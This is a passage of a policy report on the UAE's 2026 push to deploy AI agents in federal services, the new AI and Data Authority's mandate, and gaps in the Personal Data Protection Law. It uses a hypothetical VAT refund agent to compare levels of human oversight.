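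The most specific figures at the retreat came from the oil company ADNOC. Its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, who is also the industry minister, said ADNOC had more than 115 AI agents in functions such as finance, procurement and auditing. He said it had also trained 20,000 employees, who had built 3,000 active models for their own jobs. The government gave no comparable figures for its four agents.

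### The human resources assistant

An older federal system, FAHR's HR AI Agent, is better documented. According to FAHR's *UAE Government Launches HR AI Agent* (2025), it launched in September 2025 with 108 services. An employee types or speaks a request in Arabic or English. The agent reads the employee's data in Bayanati, the federal personnel system, and can answer a question or process a transaction without human involvement. FAHR expected it to save 170,000 working hours a year, or 3.4 hours for each of 50,000 employees.

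The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, includes the assistant as one of four case studies. By April the assistant supported more than 130 services. According to the Forum, the first phase focused on frequent requests for information, such as questions about policies, procedures or eligibility for a service. FAHR could measure efficiency gains in this work, and there was little risk of the system wrongly deciding a dispute.

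The Forum reports "early results" in which the agent resolved more than 80% of questions about HR law and policy by itself. FAHR had already said on launch day that 80% of legal questions would get an instant response. Answering a question is easier than resolving it, and neither source explains how anyone checked the answers for accuracy.

Al Gergawi called the Forum's report a "new international endorsement" of the UAE government, according to Aljundi's *World Economic Forum Highlights UAE Model for Agentic AI in Government Transformation*. The report is not an independent evaluation, because FAHR contributed the case study and Bin Taliah, who now heads the project's services track, signed one of the forewords. But it describes a working federal agent in more detail than anything the government published about the four agents launched in May.

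### Ninety days to launch, or to plan

On 10 June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs brought more than 300 people from 50 federal entities to a workshop in Dubai. Each entity had to choose one service or internal operation to convert and had 90 days to work on it, which put the deadline around 8 September.

Zawya's *UAE government holds agentic AI workshop* gives the fullest English version of the official account. Participants discussed criteria for choosing work for AI agents, which fall into three groups. The first covers how often entities perform a task, how many transactions it involves each year, and how many people it affects and who they are. The second covers whether the task is ready, with clear written procedures, up-to-date data and some existing automation. The third covers the expected effect on quality, cost and customer satisfaction.

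These criteria are sensible for finding work that an agent could do efficiently, but they omit how much harm a mistake would cause and how easily an official could reverse it. A simple enquiry service and a benefit payment could score equally well on volume, data and written procedures, although wrongly refusing someone the benefit would do much more harm than wrongly answering an enquiry. The question of who benefits might cover some of this, but the official account does not explain how entities should use it.

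The operations track also identified ten areas of internal work, including human resources, procurement, finance, legislative affairs, internal audit, technical support and building maintenance. Al Hammadi said the track had started by mapping federal operations and counting the AI applications that entities already had or were developing.

The 90-day cycle has three phases. An entity first selects the service or operation, then designs how it should work. The last phase is "implementation planning", which covers the application's requirements and an initial plan for carrying it out. According to the same official text, entities will also launch their chosen services within the 90 days, so the text is inconsistent about whether the cycle ends with an initial plan or a working service.

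Press reports handled the contradiction differently. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* says in one place that entities would "begin implementing" a service within 90 days, but elsewhere refers to a full launch. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* calls the whole period an "implementation cycle". The shorter official version in Sharjah 24 mentions the three phases but no launch. An entity with a finished design but no working agent in September could therefore have completed its assignment under one version but not another.

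Later in June, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court set themselves a goal of 75%, above the national target, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

### Illustration: a tax refund for a new house

UAE citizens who build a home can claim back the VAT on its construction. The Federal Tax Authority approved new refund applications worth AED 128 million in February and March 2026. The following case is hypothetical, as are its agent, its applicant and the rules the agent applies. It uses the shared systems in the 2021 policy and the kind of service the UAE Government's portal now describes.

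1. Noura has just finished a house in Sharjah. She logs in with UAE Pass and writes that she wants the tax back. The agent works out which service she needs and asks her to confirm. She can ask for a member of staff if it has misunderstood.
2. The agent lists the records it needs and asks for her permission to get them.
3. It retrieves proof of her citizenship from the federal identity authority. It also needs proof that she owns the land and that the house is complete, which it requests from Sharjah's local government through the Government Service Bus. If Sharjah has not made those records available, Noura has to upload documents that a government already holds.
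4. The agent reads the builder's invoices, which total AED 1.2 million before tax. At the 5% VAT rate, she has paid AED 60,000. One invoice for AED 100,000 has a different plot number, so AED 5,000 of the refund is in doubt.
5. The agent prepares a decision. In a cautious design, a tax officer reviews the whole claim before any money moves. In a faster one, the agent pays the undisputed AED 55,000 immediately and sends the questionable invoice to an officer. In a fully autonomous one, the agent also rejects the AED 5,000 itself, and a human sees the case only if Noura complains.
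6. The agent tells Noura the result and the reason, and saves a record of each step so that an officer can check or reverse it.

The faster design in step 5 would probably bring most of the savings, because routine payments would no longer wait for an officer. The fully autonomous design would save a little more staff time but leave applicants to find mistakes.

The April data policies matter most in step 3. Suppose Sharjah's register still lists Noura's father as the owner of the land. A clerk who saw the new deed might realise the register was out of date, but an agent that treats the register as the official source would reject the claim, and so might every other agent that used the same record. Because the data is collected once, a single correction can fix the problem everywhere, but someone needs the authority to make it and to stop the agents from acting in the meantime.

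### Doubts about the pace

Outside critics mostly accepted that agents could be useful but worried about how quickly the government planned to give them responsibility. *Human-centric AI* (2026), from India's *The Week*, warns of systems that automatically cancel a benefit or deny a pension. It suggests agents could find cases, gather evidence and recommend an action, while humans review any decision with serious consequences. Fox News raised a similar concern about moving this fast with government decisions, personal data and public trust.

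In Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, Aben Pagar, head of digital risk consulting at Konexo, praised Gulf governments' ambition. But he said their AI rules were often stronger as written policy than in daily practice, and that this gap would become more visible as projects grew beyond pilots. He wanted each system to have a named owner and people to have a way to challenge decisions that AI had influenced. He also expected problems connecting agents to older computer systems. Pagar advises organisations on these risks and was speaking about the region in general, so his comments are informed warnings, not evidence of a failure in the UAE.

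The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the 50% plan as a possible future hazard in *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), and records no actual harm. The entry carries little weight because an AI system wrote it from the announcement and the OECD does not treat it as an official view.

The World Economic Forum's report, which Al Gergawi welcomed, contains a more detailed case for caution. Its experts scored 70 common government functions on the potential value of agents, then subtracted a complexity score, which reflects the difficulty and risk of using them, to get a readiness score. For example, preparing and awarding tenders scored 3.67 for potential and 2.00 for complexity, so its readiness score was 1.67. Functions that score above 1.5 count as suitable for early use, with strong safeguards.

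Only ten of the 70 functions reached that level. Another 25 were suitable for gradual introduction after more preparation, and the remaining 35 had low readiness. Issuing and suspending licences ranked 18th, while assessing whether someone is eligible for a service ranked 61st. Although half the functions were at least moderately promising, that share does not translate directly into the UAE's target, because one function can appear in hundreds of services.

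The scores are also expert estimates for a typical government, and the UAE is better equipped than most. It has a national digital identity, a shared data exchange and strong political backing for the project, which the Forum would count in its favour. These advantages make fast deployment more feasible, but a wrong decision about someone's benefits would be just as harmful. The Forum recommends starting with the functions that are most ready and testing each system on real cases before expanding it. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that organisations will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027.

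The government's main answer is that waiting also carries risks. At the May retreat, Al Olama argued that early adopters would lead international rankings for governance and competitiveness, while slower governments risked a widening gap in capability. *The UAE is on a journey to see what Agentic AI can* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper *The National*, conceded that the timetable was ambitious but saw it as a chance to learn what works and what does not. Outsiders would find that easier to accept if the government had committed to publishing its failures. The deadline had not changed by late November, when 17 partners joined the project, according to Gokulan in *UAE's next AI leap*.

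Officials have also said that employees will remain important. Sheikh Maktoum wanted tax staff to concentrate on planning, oversight and innovation. In August the official Huda Al Hashimi described the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). But in April Sheikh Mohammed had described systems that could act "without human intervention", and in the announcements up to 10 June officials did not reserve any type of decision for a human. A ministry choosing between the three designs for Noura's refund would have found a deadline in those announcements and a warning that its minister's performance depended partly on speed, but no guidance on which design to choose.

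## The decision of 14 June 2026 and the mandate it sets out

Sheikh Mohammed approved the Authority four days after the workshop that gave 50 federal entities their 90-day assignment. Its job includes writing standards for AI in government, proposing laws, checking compliance, managing government data, running national platforms, shaping public services and advising the entities it supervises. Nearly all of this work concerns government, and neither the English nor the Arabic announcement mentions any power over private companies.

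### The English and Arabic versions

The English text from the Dubai Media Office introduces the Authority's functions with "include", and the Arabic text in Al Bayan calls them the "most prominent" ones, so neither list is presented as complete. The two texts are also not sentence-by-sentence translations of each other, and some of the differences affect how far the Authority's work would reach.

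| Subject | English version | Arabic version |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "The single national body responsible" for data, AI and digital government | The "unified national umbrella" for managing them |
| What moves | The functions of three entities | Powers and resources, "including" those of the three entities |
| Economic goal | A larger contribution to GDP from the digital economy | A larger contribution to GDP from AI |
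| Data sharing | "Across federal entities" | "Between entities", without the word "federal" |
| Digital services | Oversee their design and delivery | Manage the system for designing and delivering them |
| Federal digital infrastructure | No mention | Develop it and prepare it to connect government systems |

The new authority is probably better described as an "umbrella" than as a single responsible body, because the federal identity authority still issues digital identities and the human resources authority still has its own AI agent. The word "including" also allows the government to transfer work from other bodies later.

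The difference over data sharing could matter most. In the earlier example of Noura's tax refund, the agent needed a land record from Sharjah's local government. Only the Arabic wording could cover that record, but an announcement cannot oblige an emirate to hand over its records.

The two economic goals would also need different measurements. An online grocer that uses no AI adds to the digital economy, while a factory that uses AI to spot faulty parts adds to AI's economic contribution but may not count as a digital business. The English version uses the AI Office's full name, which includes "Digital Economy", so that part of Al Olama's portfolio probably moves too, though the Arabic version refers only to the office of the minister of state for AI.

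### Policy, standards and compliance

The Authority will propose national policies, strategies and legislation. Its proposals are not binding by themselves, because the Cabinet approves policies and the president signs decree-laws. Ata (2026), in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*, described the Authority as "developing legislation", which sounds stronger than the official "proposing". The Authority might propose, for example, that ministries tell people when AI has played a major part in a decision about them. The decree-law on government AI announced in December contains a duty of this kind, but Al Bayan does not identify who proposed it.

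The Authority will also develop and lead the national AI strategy. A strategy can set priorities and attract money, but it does not legally bind ministries. The announcement does not mention the UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which has supervised the existing strategy, so the two bodies' roles could overlap. A serious dispute is unlikely because Al Olama chairs both.

The Authority is also tasked with ensuring "alignment and integration" between federal and local digital projects. For example, it might try to get all seven emirates to use the same format for digital birth certificates, so that any ministry's software could read them. The announcement does not include a way to compel an emirate that prefers its own format, so the Authority would have to rely on persuasion or other federal laws.

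Federal entities will have to comply with the Authority's standards, which will cover data management, AI, digital transformation and government services. The Arabic version adds technical specifications and working manuals.

Official statistics are one area that needs such standards. In August a committee of the Federal National Council found no clear national rules for using AI tools in statistical work, according to Emarat Al Youm's *لجنة برلمانية توصي بإطار وطني موحد للحوكمة الرقمية* (2026). The committee called for strict controls on which data staff may share with these tools, how the tools process it and how much privacy it needs. The Federal Competitiveness and Statistics Centre said it did not use generative AI in national statistics and that regulating such tools was outside its remit. The Authority seems the natural body to write these rules. For instance, it could let statisticians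 use AI to summarise published tables but forbid them from uploading individual survey answers to a commercial chatbot.

Neither version explains how the Authority will check that federal entities follow its standards, or what will happen if they do not. TDRA's main tool was a report to the Cabinet, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the Authority will have a stronger one.

A rule about AI-generated spokespeople would show the limits of this power. On 18 June the government announced Zayed, an AI-generated spokesperson for the Presidential Court's international work, according to Global Government Forum. Digital Dubai, which runs digital services for Dubai's government, had already created an AI-generated family of four to explain those services. If the Authority required every government avatar to be labelled as AI, the Presidential Court would have to label Zayed, assuming it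 counts as a federal entity for this purpose. The Authority could only encourage Digital Dubai to label its family, and the rule would not cover a private bank's avatar.

Companies that work for the government could still be affected. A ministry might write the Authority's standards into a software supplier's contract, and the December decree-law also covers outside organisations and people who carry out government tasks. A company that runs a visa agent for a ministry would then have to follow the rules for that agent, but not for the software it uses to recruit its own staff.

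Morgan Lewis expects the Authority to enforce the Personal Data Protection Law against private companies too. The expectation is reasonable because the UAE Data Office is part of the merger, but neither version of the announcement mentions personal data, privacy or complaints from the public.

### Platforms, services and advice

The Authority will manage government data so that it is accurate, available and easy to share. It will also run national data platforms that use AI to help officials make decisions. An education ministry planning new schools, for example, could combine birth records, residence permits and existing enrolment to estimate where classrooms will run short. Federal entities might have to supply data in the required format, but the ministry would still decide where to build. According to the Arabic version, the Authority will also help important sectors use data to build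 AI applications. This could include helping private hospitals or energy companies, although the wording imposes no duty on them.

The Authority is meant to make public services "proactive", so that the government offers a service before anyone applies. For example, after a hospital registers a birth, the system could send the parents a single form for the baby's identity card, passport and health record. The Authority could design the form and connect the systems, but the bodies that issue the documents would still need to agree on who checks the information and who corrects mistakes. The English "oversee" suggests that those bodies would keep running their own services, while the Arabic "manage" suggests a more direct role for the Authority, though it applies to the overall system and not to each service.

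Entities can choose whether to use the AI and Data Authority's research and advisory work. The Federal Tax Authority, for example, could ask for help testing whether its auditing agent selects small businesses too often. The Arabic version refers specifically to advising federal entities. It also tasks the AI and Data Authority with unifying research and development efforts, but does not specify whether that includes universities or companies.

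The Authority will coordinate with other countries and build international partnerships on AI, data and digital government. It might negotiate an arrangement that lets Emiratis use their digital signatures abroad. Such an arrangement would bind the UAE only after the government had formally accepted it.

### What stays with TDRA and the cybersecurity bodies

TDRA remains the telecoms regulator, but its digital government sector is due to move to the Authority. The announcement does not list the systems involved. UAE Pass, the Government Service Bus and the complaints service Tawasul 171 would presumably move, as they are central to digital government. The government network FedNet probably would too, because the Arabic version of the announcement includes federal digital infrastructure.

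It is less clear which body will be responsible for digital signatures. TDRA licenses the businesses that vouch for electronic signatures and seals. If officials treat this licensing as part of digital government, the Authority would gain a power over private companies that its announced functions do not include. If licensing stays with TDRA, the Authority could still run the app that people use to sign documents. Either arrangement could work, but moving the licensing power would seem to require a change in the law.

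The law firm Morgan Lewis raises a similar question about connected devices, the everyday equipment that sends and receives data over a network. TDRA has been the main federal body overseeing these devices, including how they handle data. Morgan Lewis suggests that TDRA could keep responsibility for connectivity while the Authority oversees data, and expects this to be one of the first jurisdictional questions the Authority faces.

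Suppose a company sells a heart monitor that sends readings to a doctor over the mobile network. Under that division, TDRA would ensure the monitor did not interfere with other radio equipment, and the Authority would set rules for storing the readings. But a security flaw that let an outsider intercept the signal and read the patient's data would concern both bodies. The company would need to know which one to notify first, and whether approval from one was enough to keep selling the device. The Authority's role would also depend on whether its standards applied to private companies.

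The Authority's role in cybersecurity also caused confusion in the press. MITSMR Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* describes the Authority as overseeing cybersecurity. The official English version limits it to "support" for cybersecurity efforts and for managing the security of government information. None of the three merged bodies is the national cybersecurity agency, and the government has had a separate head of cybersecurity since 2020.

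The Arabic sentence is slightly ambiguous. It can mean that the Authority will support both tasks, as in the English version, or that it will support cybersecurity and directly manage the security of government information. Even the broader reading would cover only the government's own information. After an attack on a ministry's database, the Authority might restore the damaged records and change its technical standards, but the announcement does not suggest that it would lead the national response or investigate the attackers.

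### Who decides when the Authority and the Agentic AI Project disagree

The Authority's mandate overlaps with the work of the officials who run the Agentic AI Project. The Authority sets standards for government services and oversees their design, while Al Gergawi's team at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs helps entities choose services to convert and follows up on their progress. The June announcement does not mention the project's committees or explain how the Authority should work with them.

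A disagreement could easily arise over human review. Suppose the Authority's standard requires an official to check every refusal of a housing benefit. The responsible ministry finds that the checks add two weeks to each case, and the project's leaders want the agent in service before the deadline. The Authority could declare the ministry non-compliant. But the government has promised to assess the minister partly on speed, so the minister would have a personal reason to side with the project's leaders.

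Only the Cabinet seems able to settle the matter formally, but Sheikh Mohammed, who chairs it, also set the project's deadline. He might still favour a slower and safer design, especially after a public mistake, but under the published arrangements the Authority does not have the final decision on safety.

Sheikh Mansour could also influence the outcome, because his Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development normally reviews policies and draft laws before they reach the Cabinet, and he is responsible for delivering the project. Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* describes the renaming of this council as giving the AI transformation direct executive authority. Officially, the council has a more modest role, monitoring and making recommendations while the Cabinet decides, but the Authority's proposals would still need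 to get through its review.

In September the council reviewed the project's second phase, Al Bayan reported, and in October it discussed progress on the national technical system for agentic AI, according to Emarat Al Youm. The Authority's announced work on digital infrastructure and data platforms seems to overlap with that system.

By late November, other senior figures had taken visible roles. Sky News Arabia's *"ميره" وFedAI* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved a personal AI assistant as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services. The assistant falls within the Authority's announced work on digital services, but the Cabinet made the decision. The Cabinet also presented FedAI, its new government AI platform, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Two days later, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's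 crown prince and a deputy prime minister, was overseeing an expansion of the government's AI partnerships, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026).

The Authority and the project's leaders are not necessarily in conflict. Al Olama has held a senior post in the Prime Minister's Office, so he and the project's leaders may settle most differences informally. This can be quick, but it depends on the people involved. A junior official who thinks an agent is unsafe would still need to know whose instruction to follow.

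The December decree-law on government AI clarifies the Cabinet's role. According to Al Bayan, the Cabinet will issue general rules for using and evaluating these systems and decide who is responsible for supervision. It may also make special rules for an entity, sector or type of work when the head of a federal entity requests them. The housing minister in the example could therefore ask the Cabinet for a different review rule. Al Bayan does not mention any requirement to consult the Authority first.

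### Setting the rules, running the systems and checking compliance

The official argument for the merger is that one mandate will bring data, AI and digital government into "a single national ecosystem". Morgan Lewis makes the case more strongly, calling the decision a deliberate attempt to end fragmentation that had left doubts about jurisdiction and enforcement. After the merger, a ministry building a chatbot could take its questions about data, AI and digital services to one authority.

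This could save time and prevent contradictions. Otherwise, a ministry might follow an AI guide that recommends keeping every conversation to improve the system, then discover that a data rule requires it to delete them. The people writing the standards would also work alongside those running the shared systems, so they could learn quickly when a rule was impractical.

The merger would reduce fragmentation less than the phrase "single national body" suggests. Because the Data Office was never fully operational, the biggest practical change is probably that TDRA's digital government staff and systems move under the AI minister. The identity authority, the cybersecurity bodies, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the individual emirates keep important parts of the work, and the Agentic AI Project has added several committees. Asking the Authority first would therefore help the ministry with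 its chatbot, but the ministry might still need several other approvals.

The main objection to the merger is that the Authority will check work it took part in. It may write a data standard, run the platform that applies the standard, advise a ministry on using the platform and then decide whether the ministry has complied. MITSMR Middle East describes a related "dual mandate" to speed up the adoption of AI while building safeguards that the public can trust. It suggests that these safeguards include audits of AI models, tests for bias, controls on access to data and procedures for referring high-impact decisions to someone more senior. The official announcement does not list these measures.

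Suppose the Authority's national platform wrongly merges the records of two men with the same name. A ministry's agent then rejects one man's benefit claim because the merged record lists the other man's house as his. The Authority's compliance staff might find that the ministry followed every instruction and that their own colleagues caused the mistake. They would then have to criticise a platform their chairman was responsible for and perhaps delay a project the prime minister supported. An honest investigator could still do so, but blaming the ministry for missing the error would be easier.

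TDRA already wrote standards for systems it ran itself, so this problem predates the merger. But the Authority would also combine these roles for AI and government data. It would absorb the Data Office too, which was legally separate from TDRA. Had that office opened, it could have examined TDRA's systems from the outside, to the extent that data protection law covered them. The merger removes that potential check, although people lose little protection they actually had.

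Separating every role would also have drawbacks, because an independent inspector might know less about the systems, take longer to approve changes and repeat tests the operator had already done. A more practical arrangement might keep the merged body but give its compliance unit a protected head who reports directly to the Cabinet, and require outside audits of the Authority's own platforms. The founding law could include these safeguards, so the objection is partly about whether to merge the roles and partly about how to write that law.

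### An authority without a published law

Almost six months after the announcement, the government does not appear to have published that law. The June text also names no board, budget or director general. In early September Al Bayan repeated much of the June description without adding these details. It did say that the Authority "leads" the data and AI system, where the June text had "will lead". The change of tense may reflect real progress, but in a newspaper's background paragraph it is weak evidence that the Authority has staff or has started work.

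The National Media Authority, created in 2025, also combined three existing bodies under the Cabinet: the UAE Media Council, the National Media Office and the state news agency WAM. In that case, however, the government announced a decree-law that had already been issued, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government Issues a Federal Decree-Law* (2025). The new authority took over the functions, rights and obligations of the three bodies. The text of the decree-law, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law No. (11) of 2025* (2025), cites the law that created the National Media Office.

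The AI merger may need more complicated drafting, which could explain some of the delay. Lawyers have to remove digital government from a telecoms law that will otherwise stay in force, deal with the Data Office's law and decide what happens to TDRA's role in electronic signatures.

Unless an unpublished law exists, TDRA keeps its digital government powers and the Data Office still exists as a legal body. Officials could already be working together under Al Olama, much as the telecoms regulator handled digital government before its law listed that work. But the regulator's founding law let the Cabinet give it extra tasks, and the Authority has no published equivalent.

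The gap matters most to those outside government. A cloud company would want to know whether the Authority is a legal person that can sign a five-year contract. Until a founding law settles this, the company would be safer signing with TDRA or another existing body. A ministry ordered to shut down an AI agent could likewise ask which legal power supported the order. A Cabinet instruction would probably be enough in practice, but the order's legal force would then come from the Cabinet, not from an independent power of the Authority.

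The lack of a named director general is less serious legally but could slow the merger. Al Olama is also a minister, so someone else will probably have to manage the daily work of combining staff, budgets and computer systems. If the government creates a board under its usual rules, the director general cannot sit on it, which would at least partly separate running the systems from supervising the people who run them.

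The Cabinet could give the Authority a clearer role before settling all of this. It still has to decide who will supervise AI systems under the December decree-law, and the Authority is an obvious candidate. If chosen, the Authority would have a specific supervisory job under a federal law, but would still need a legal basis for its staff, contracts and other functions.

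## Data protection and AI rules before and after the merger

The Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) has been in force since January 2022, but no regulator has put it into practice. The Authority is due to take over the UAE Data Office and, with it, the job of implementing the law. The PDPL covers private companies and exempts government bodies, but the Authority's announced work is almost entirely about government. A decree-law announced in December 2026 covers AI in federal entities but not in private companies.

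### What the PDPL requires

The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021, official English text) applies to companies in the UAE that process personal data and to companies abroad that process data about people in the UAE. Personal data is any information that can identify someone directly or indirectly, such as a name, a voice or a location. Data about health, religious beliefs, ethnic origin or criminal records counts as sensitive, as do biometrics such as fingerprints.

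Article 4 prohibits companies from processing personal data without the person's consent, with eleven exceptions, the last of which covers any cases that later regulations add. For example, a company does not need consent to carry out a contract with the person, meet a duty under another law, defend a legal claim or protect public health. An online shop can use a customer's address to deliver a sofa. It would probably need consent to analyse the customer's purchases and predict what they will buy next, because the list has no general exception for a company's own business interests. But Article 5 lets a company reuse data for a purpose "similar or close" to the original one, so the shop could argue that it does not need consent for this analysis.

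Consent must be clear and easy to withdraw, and the company must be able to prove it has consent. People can ask a company, free of charge, what types of their data it processes, why, and who it shares the data with. They can also have mistakes corrected, get a copy of their data to take to a competitor, stop direct marketing and, in some cases, have their data deleted. The company can refuse a request for information if the request is excessively repetitive or would expose someone else's data.

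The rules on sending data abroad depend on the destination. Article 22 allows transfers to places with their own data protection law and a body that can enforce it, but the UAE Data Office must approve these cases. For other destinations, Article 23 allows transfers on other grounds, including the person's explicit consent or a contract that binds the foreign company to the PDPL's standards. A Dubai shop that stores its records in a country without a data protection law could use such a contract.

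After a data breach that threatens people's privacy, the company must notify the Data Office and the people affected. It must tell the office what happened, roughly how many records were involved, what the likely effects are and what it is doing about them. The law leaves the deadline to its implementing regulations, the detailed rules the Cabinet was supposed to issue.

### Decisions made by software

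Article 18 gives people the right to object to decisions that result from automated processing, especially those that affect their legal position or harm them. This includes processing by systems with "limited human supervision and intervention", so a lender could not avoid the article just by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends.

The right to object does not apply when the person's contract provides for automated decisions, another law requires them, or the person consented in advance. A lender could therefore prevent objections by providing for automated decisions in its loan agreement. But the article's final paragraph requires a company to involve a human in reviewing an automated decision if the person asks, and it lists no exceptions. A borrower who has signed away the right to object still seems to have the right to a human review.

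That right is still fairly limited. The law does not set a deadline for the review or require the reviewer to give reasons. People can ask which decisions about them were automated, but the company does not have to explain how the software made those decisions. The company also does not have to tell people that it uses automation before it starts processing their data, so a rejected applicant may not know to ask.

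Article 21 also requires companies to carry out an assessment before they use automation to evaluate people systematically in ways that seriously affect them. The assessment must cover whether the processing is necessary, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. For example, a bank would have to do this before letting software decide who gets a mortgage, unless separate banking legislation covered the data.

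### When a federal agent says no

None of these rights applies against a ministry. Article 2 excludes government entities that control or process personal data. It also excludes data held by the security and judicial authorities, and "government data", a term the law does not define. But the law's definition of an "establishment" includes government-owned companies, so a state-owned property company, for example, seems to fall under the PDPL.

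In the earlier example, Noura claimed a VAT refund on her new house. In the fully autonomous design, the agent refused AED 5,000 of it because one invoice had the wrong plot number. If a private insurer's software had rejected her claim for a similar reason, she could have asked for a human review under Article 18 of the PDPL. She has no such right under the PDPL here because the Federal Tax Authority is a government entity.

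The December decree-law on AI in federal entities would help her somewhat. The comparison below draws on the PDPL's text and Al Bayan's account of the decree-law.

| | PDPL | December 2026 decree-law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies, including state-owned ones | Federal entities and those who carry out tasks for them |
| Telling people about automation | On request | Required when AI had a substantial role in a decision with legal effect on a particular person, subject to secrecy and security |
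| Human review | On request | In proportion to the use, its risk and the system's autonomy |
| Right to challenge a decision | Yes, with three exceptions | Only where other legislation already provides one |
| Supervisor | UAE Data Office | For the Cabinet to decide |

The tax authority would have to tell Noura that an agent had a substantial role in refusing her AED 5,000, even if she did not ask. This is better than the PDPL's rule, but she could not insist on a human review because the decree-law leaves the form of human oversight to the Cabinet's rules. An official might check every refusal or only a monthly sample. The decree-law also protects existing rights of complaint and appeal without creating new ones, so her ability to challenge the refusal would depend on tax law.

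The decree-law also prohibits AI from replacing an official where the law gives that official discretion, although the AI may analyse the case and recommend an outcome. Rejecting an invoice because of its plot number applies a fixed rule, so an agent could perhaps do it alone. If Noura had applied late and the law let a tax official decide whether to accept her excuse, the agent could not make the final decision.

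Many cases mix rules with judgement, and entities under pressure to meet the 50% target will have a reason to classify them as rule-based. The decree-law requires entities to assess and classify the risks before and during use, which should expose some of these cases. Its main purpose is to make AI decisions easier, because it lets federal entities use AI without amending each law that gives them their powers. Al Bayan does not give a start date or mention any penalty for an entity that breaks the rules.

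These two laws give less protection to people who deal with an emirate's government. The PDPL's exclusion applies to local as well as federal bodies, and the December decree-law does not cover local ones. If an agent used by Sharjah's land department wrongly refused to register Noura's deed, she would have to rely on Sharjah's own rules or on other federal legislation.

### Why nobody enforces the PDPL

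The PDPL depends on regulations that do not appear to exist. Article 28 required the Cabinet to issue them within six months of September 2021, so they are more than four and a half years late. Companies have six months to comply once the regulations are issued, and the Cabinet can double that period. Companies can therefore argue that the period has not started.

Penalties are also missing, as the law sets no fines itself. Article 26 requires the Cabinet to decide which acts count as violations and what the penalties are. The Cabinet can also let an emirate's authorities exercise some of the Data Office's powers. The regulations, the penalties and this delegation all require a proposal from the Data Office's director general, so the process cannot start if that post is vacant.

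The doubt Morgan Lewis raises about who supervises private companies arises because the Data Office never became fully operational. The PDPL does name the office as the body that receives complaints, examines them and imposes penalties. A customer whose bookshop sold their purchase history without permission would therefore have a legal right to complain, but no working office would handle the complaint.

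Investigations might have been slow even with a fully staffed office. A company must hand over its register of data processing whenever the office asks, but under Article 7 the office needs a decision from a judicial authority to demand other information. A company can contest a penalty by complaining to the office's director general within 30 days, and must do so before taking it further.

The PDPL excludes health, banking and credit data that other legislation covers. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE* lists federal rules for banks and healthcare providers, and TDRA has its own rules for telecoms customers. So the gap is widest for businesses with no sector regulator for data, such as shops, landlords and employers.

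### What lawyers expected from the Authority

Morgan Lewis reported a day after the June announcement that the market expected the Authority to finish the regulations and start enforcing the PDPL. The firm thought the conditions for progress were in place for the first time, but it was unsure whether progress would come quickly or whether the Authority would initially put AI governance and digital government ahead of data protection.

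Another law firm, Al Tamimi, was more cautious, writing in *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* that the Authority's practical importance depends on whether its formal mandate includes powers to make rules, supervise and enforce. MENA Startup Digest went further than either firm in *UAE's New AI and Data Regulator Raises Compliance Stakes for Businesses*, telling companies that the Authority "will oversee" the PDPL and that breaches may lead to investigations and penalties. The June announcement does not mention the PDPL, so the Digest's claim is a prediction.

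So far, events have supported the lawyers' doubts more than their expectations. By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have issued the regulations, published a list of penalties or announced a PDPL case against a company, but it had issued a decree-law to help federal entities use AI. Officials may have put AI first because the Agentic AI Project has a deadline and affects ministers' performance reviews, while the PDPL's only deadline passed in 2022.

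The PDPL defines its regulator as the office established by Decree-Law 44, so the Authority would need a clause in its founding law or an amendment to the PDPL before it could clearly exercise the regulator's powers. If the Cabinet then issued the regulations in January 2027, companies would have until July 2027 to comply, or until January 2028 with the full extension. The first fines for breaking the PDPL could be more than a year away even if officials started now.

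### How the financial free zones do it

The DIFC and the ADGM both have working data protection regulators. The DIFC's current data protection law took effect on 1 July 2020 and became enforceable three months later, according to DataGuidance. Like the PDPL, the DIFC's *Data Protection Law* gives people rights to access, correct and delete their data, and has a separate article on automated decisions. The main difference is that the DIFC has a commissioner to enforce these rights.

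Morgan Lewis describes both zones' commissioners as issuing decisions, imposing sanctions and publishing guidance on companies' duties. The firm doesn't give the number of cases or the size of any fine, so its account doesn't show how severe their enforcement is. Morgan Lewis suggests that the Authority build on the commissioners' practice, which would spare companies working in several jurisdictions from conflicting interpretations of similar rules.

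Al Tamimi's *What's ahead for digital and data regulation across MENA* discusses organisations in the ADGM that process data in the public interest, such as insurers, or schools handling a child's safety. The firm expected supervisors in 2026 to focus on records of what these organisations do with data, assessments that justify relying on the public interest, and independent tests of who can access the files. This is specific enough for a school to prepare for an inspection, but lawyers cannot give mainland companies similar advice about the PDPL until it has a regulator and regulations.

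The DIFC also has a binding rule on AI, Regulation 10, introduced in late 2023. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) explains that it governs how autonomous and semi-autonomous systems process personal data. It supplements the zone's data protection law and borrows concepts from OECD guidelines and from British and EU law. Companies have to give clear notice and use settings that favour privacy, according to Latham & Watkins. The website Noqta dates the start of enforcement to 1 January 2026, which gave companies more than two years to list their AI systems and prepare.

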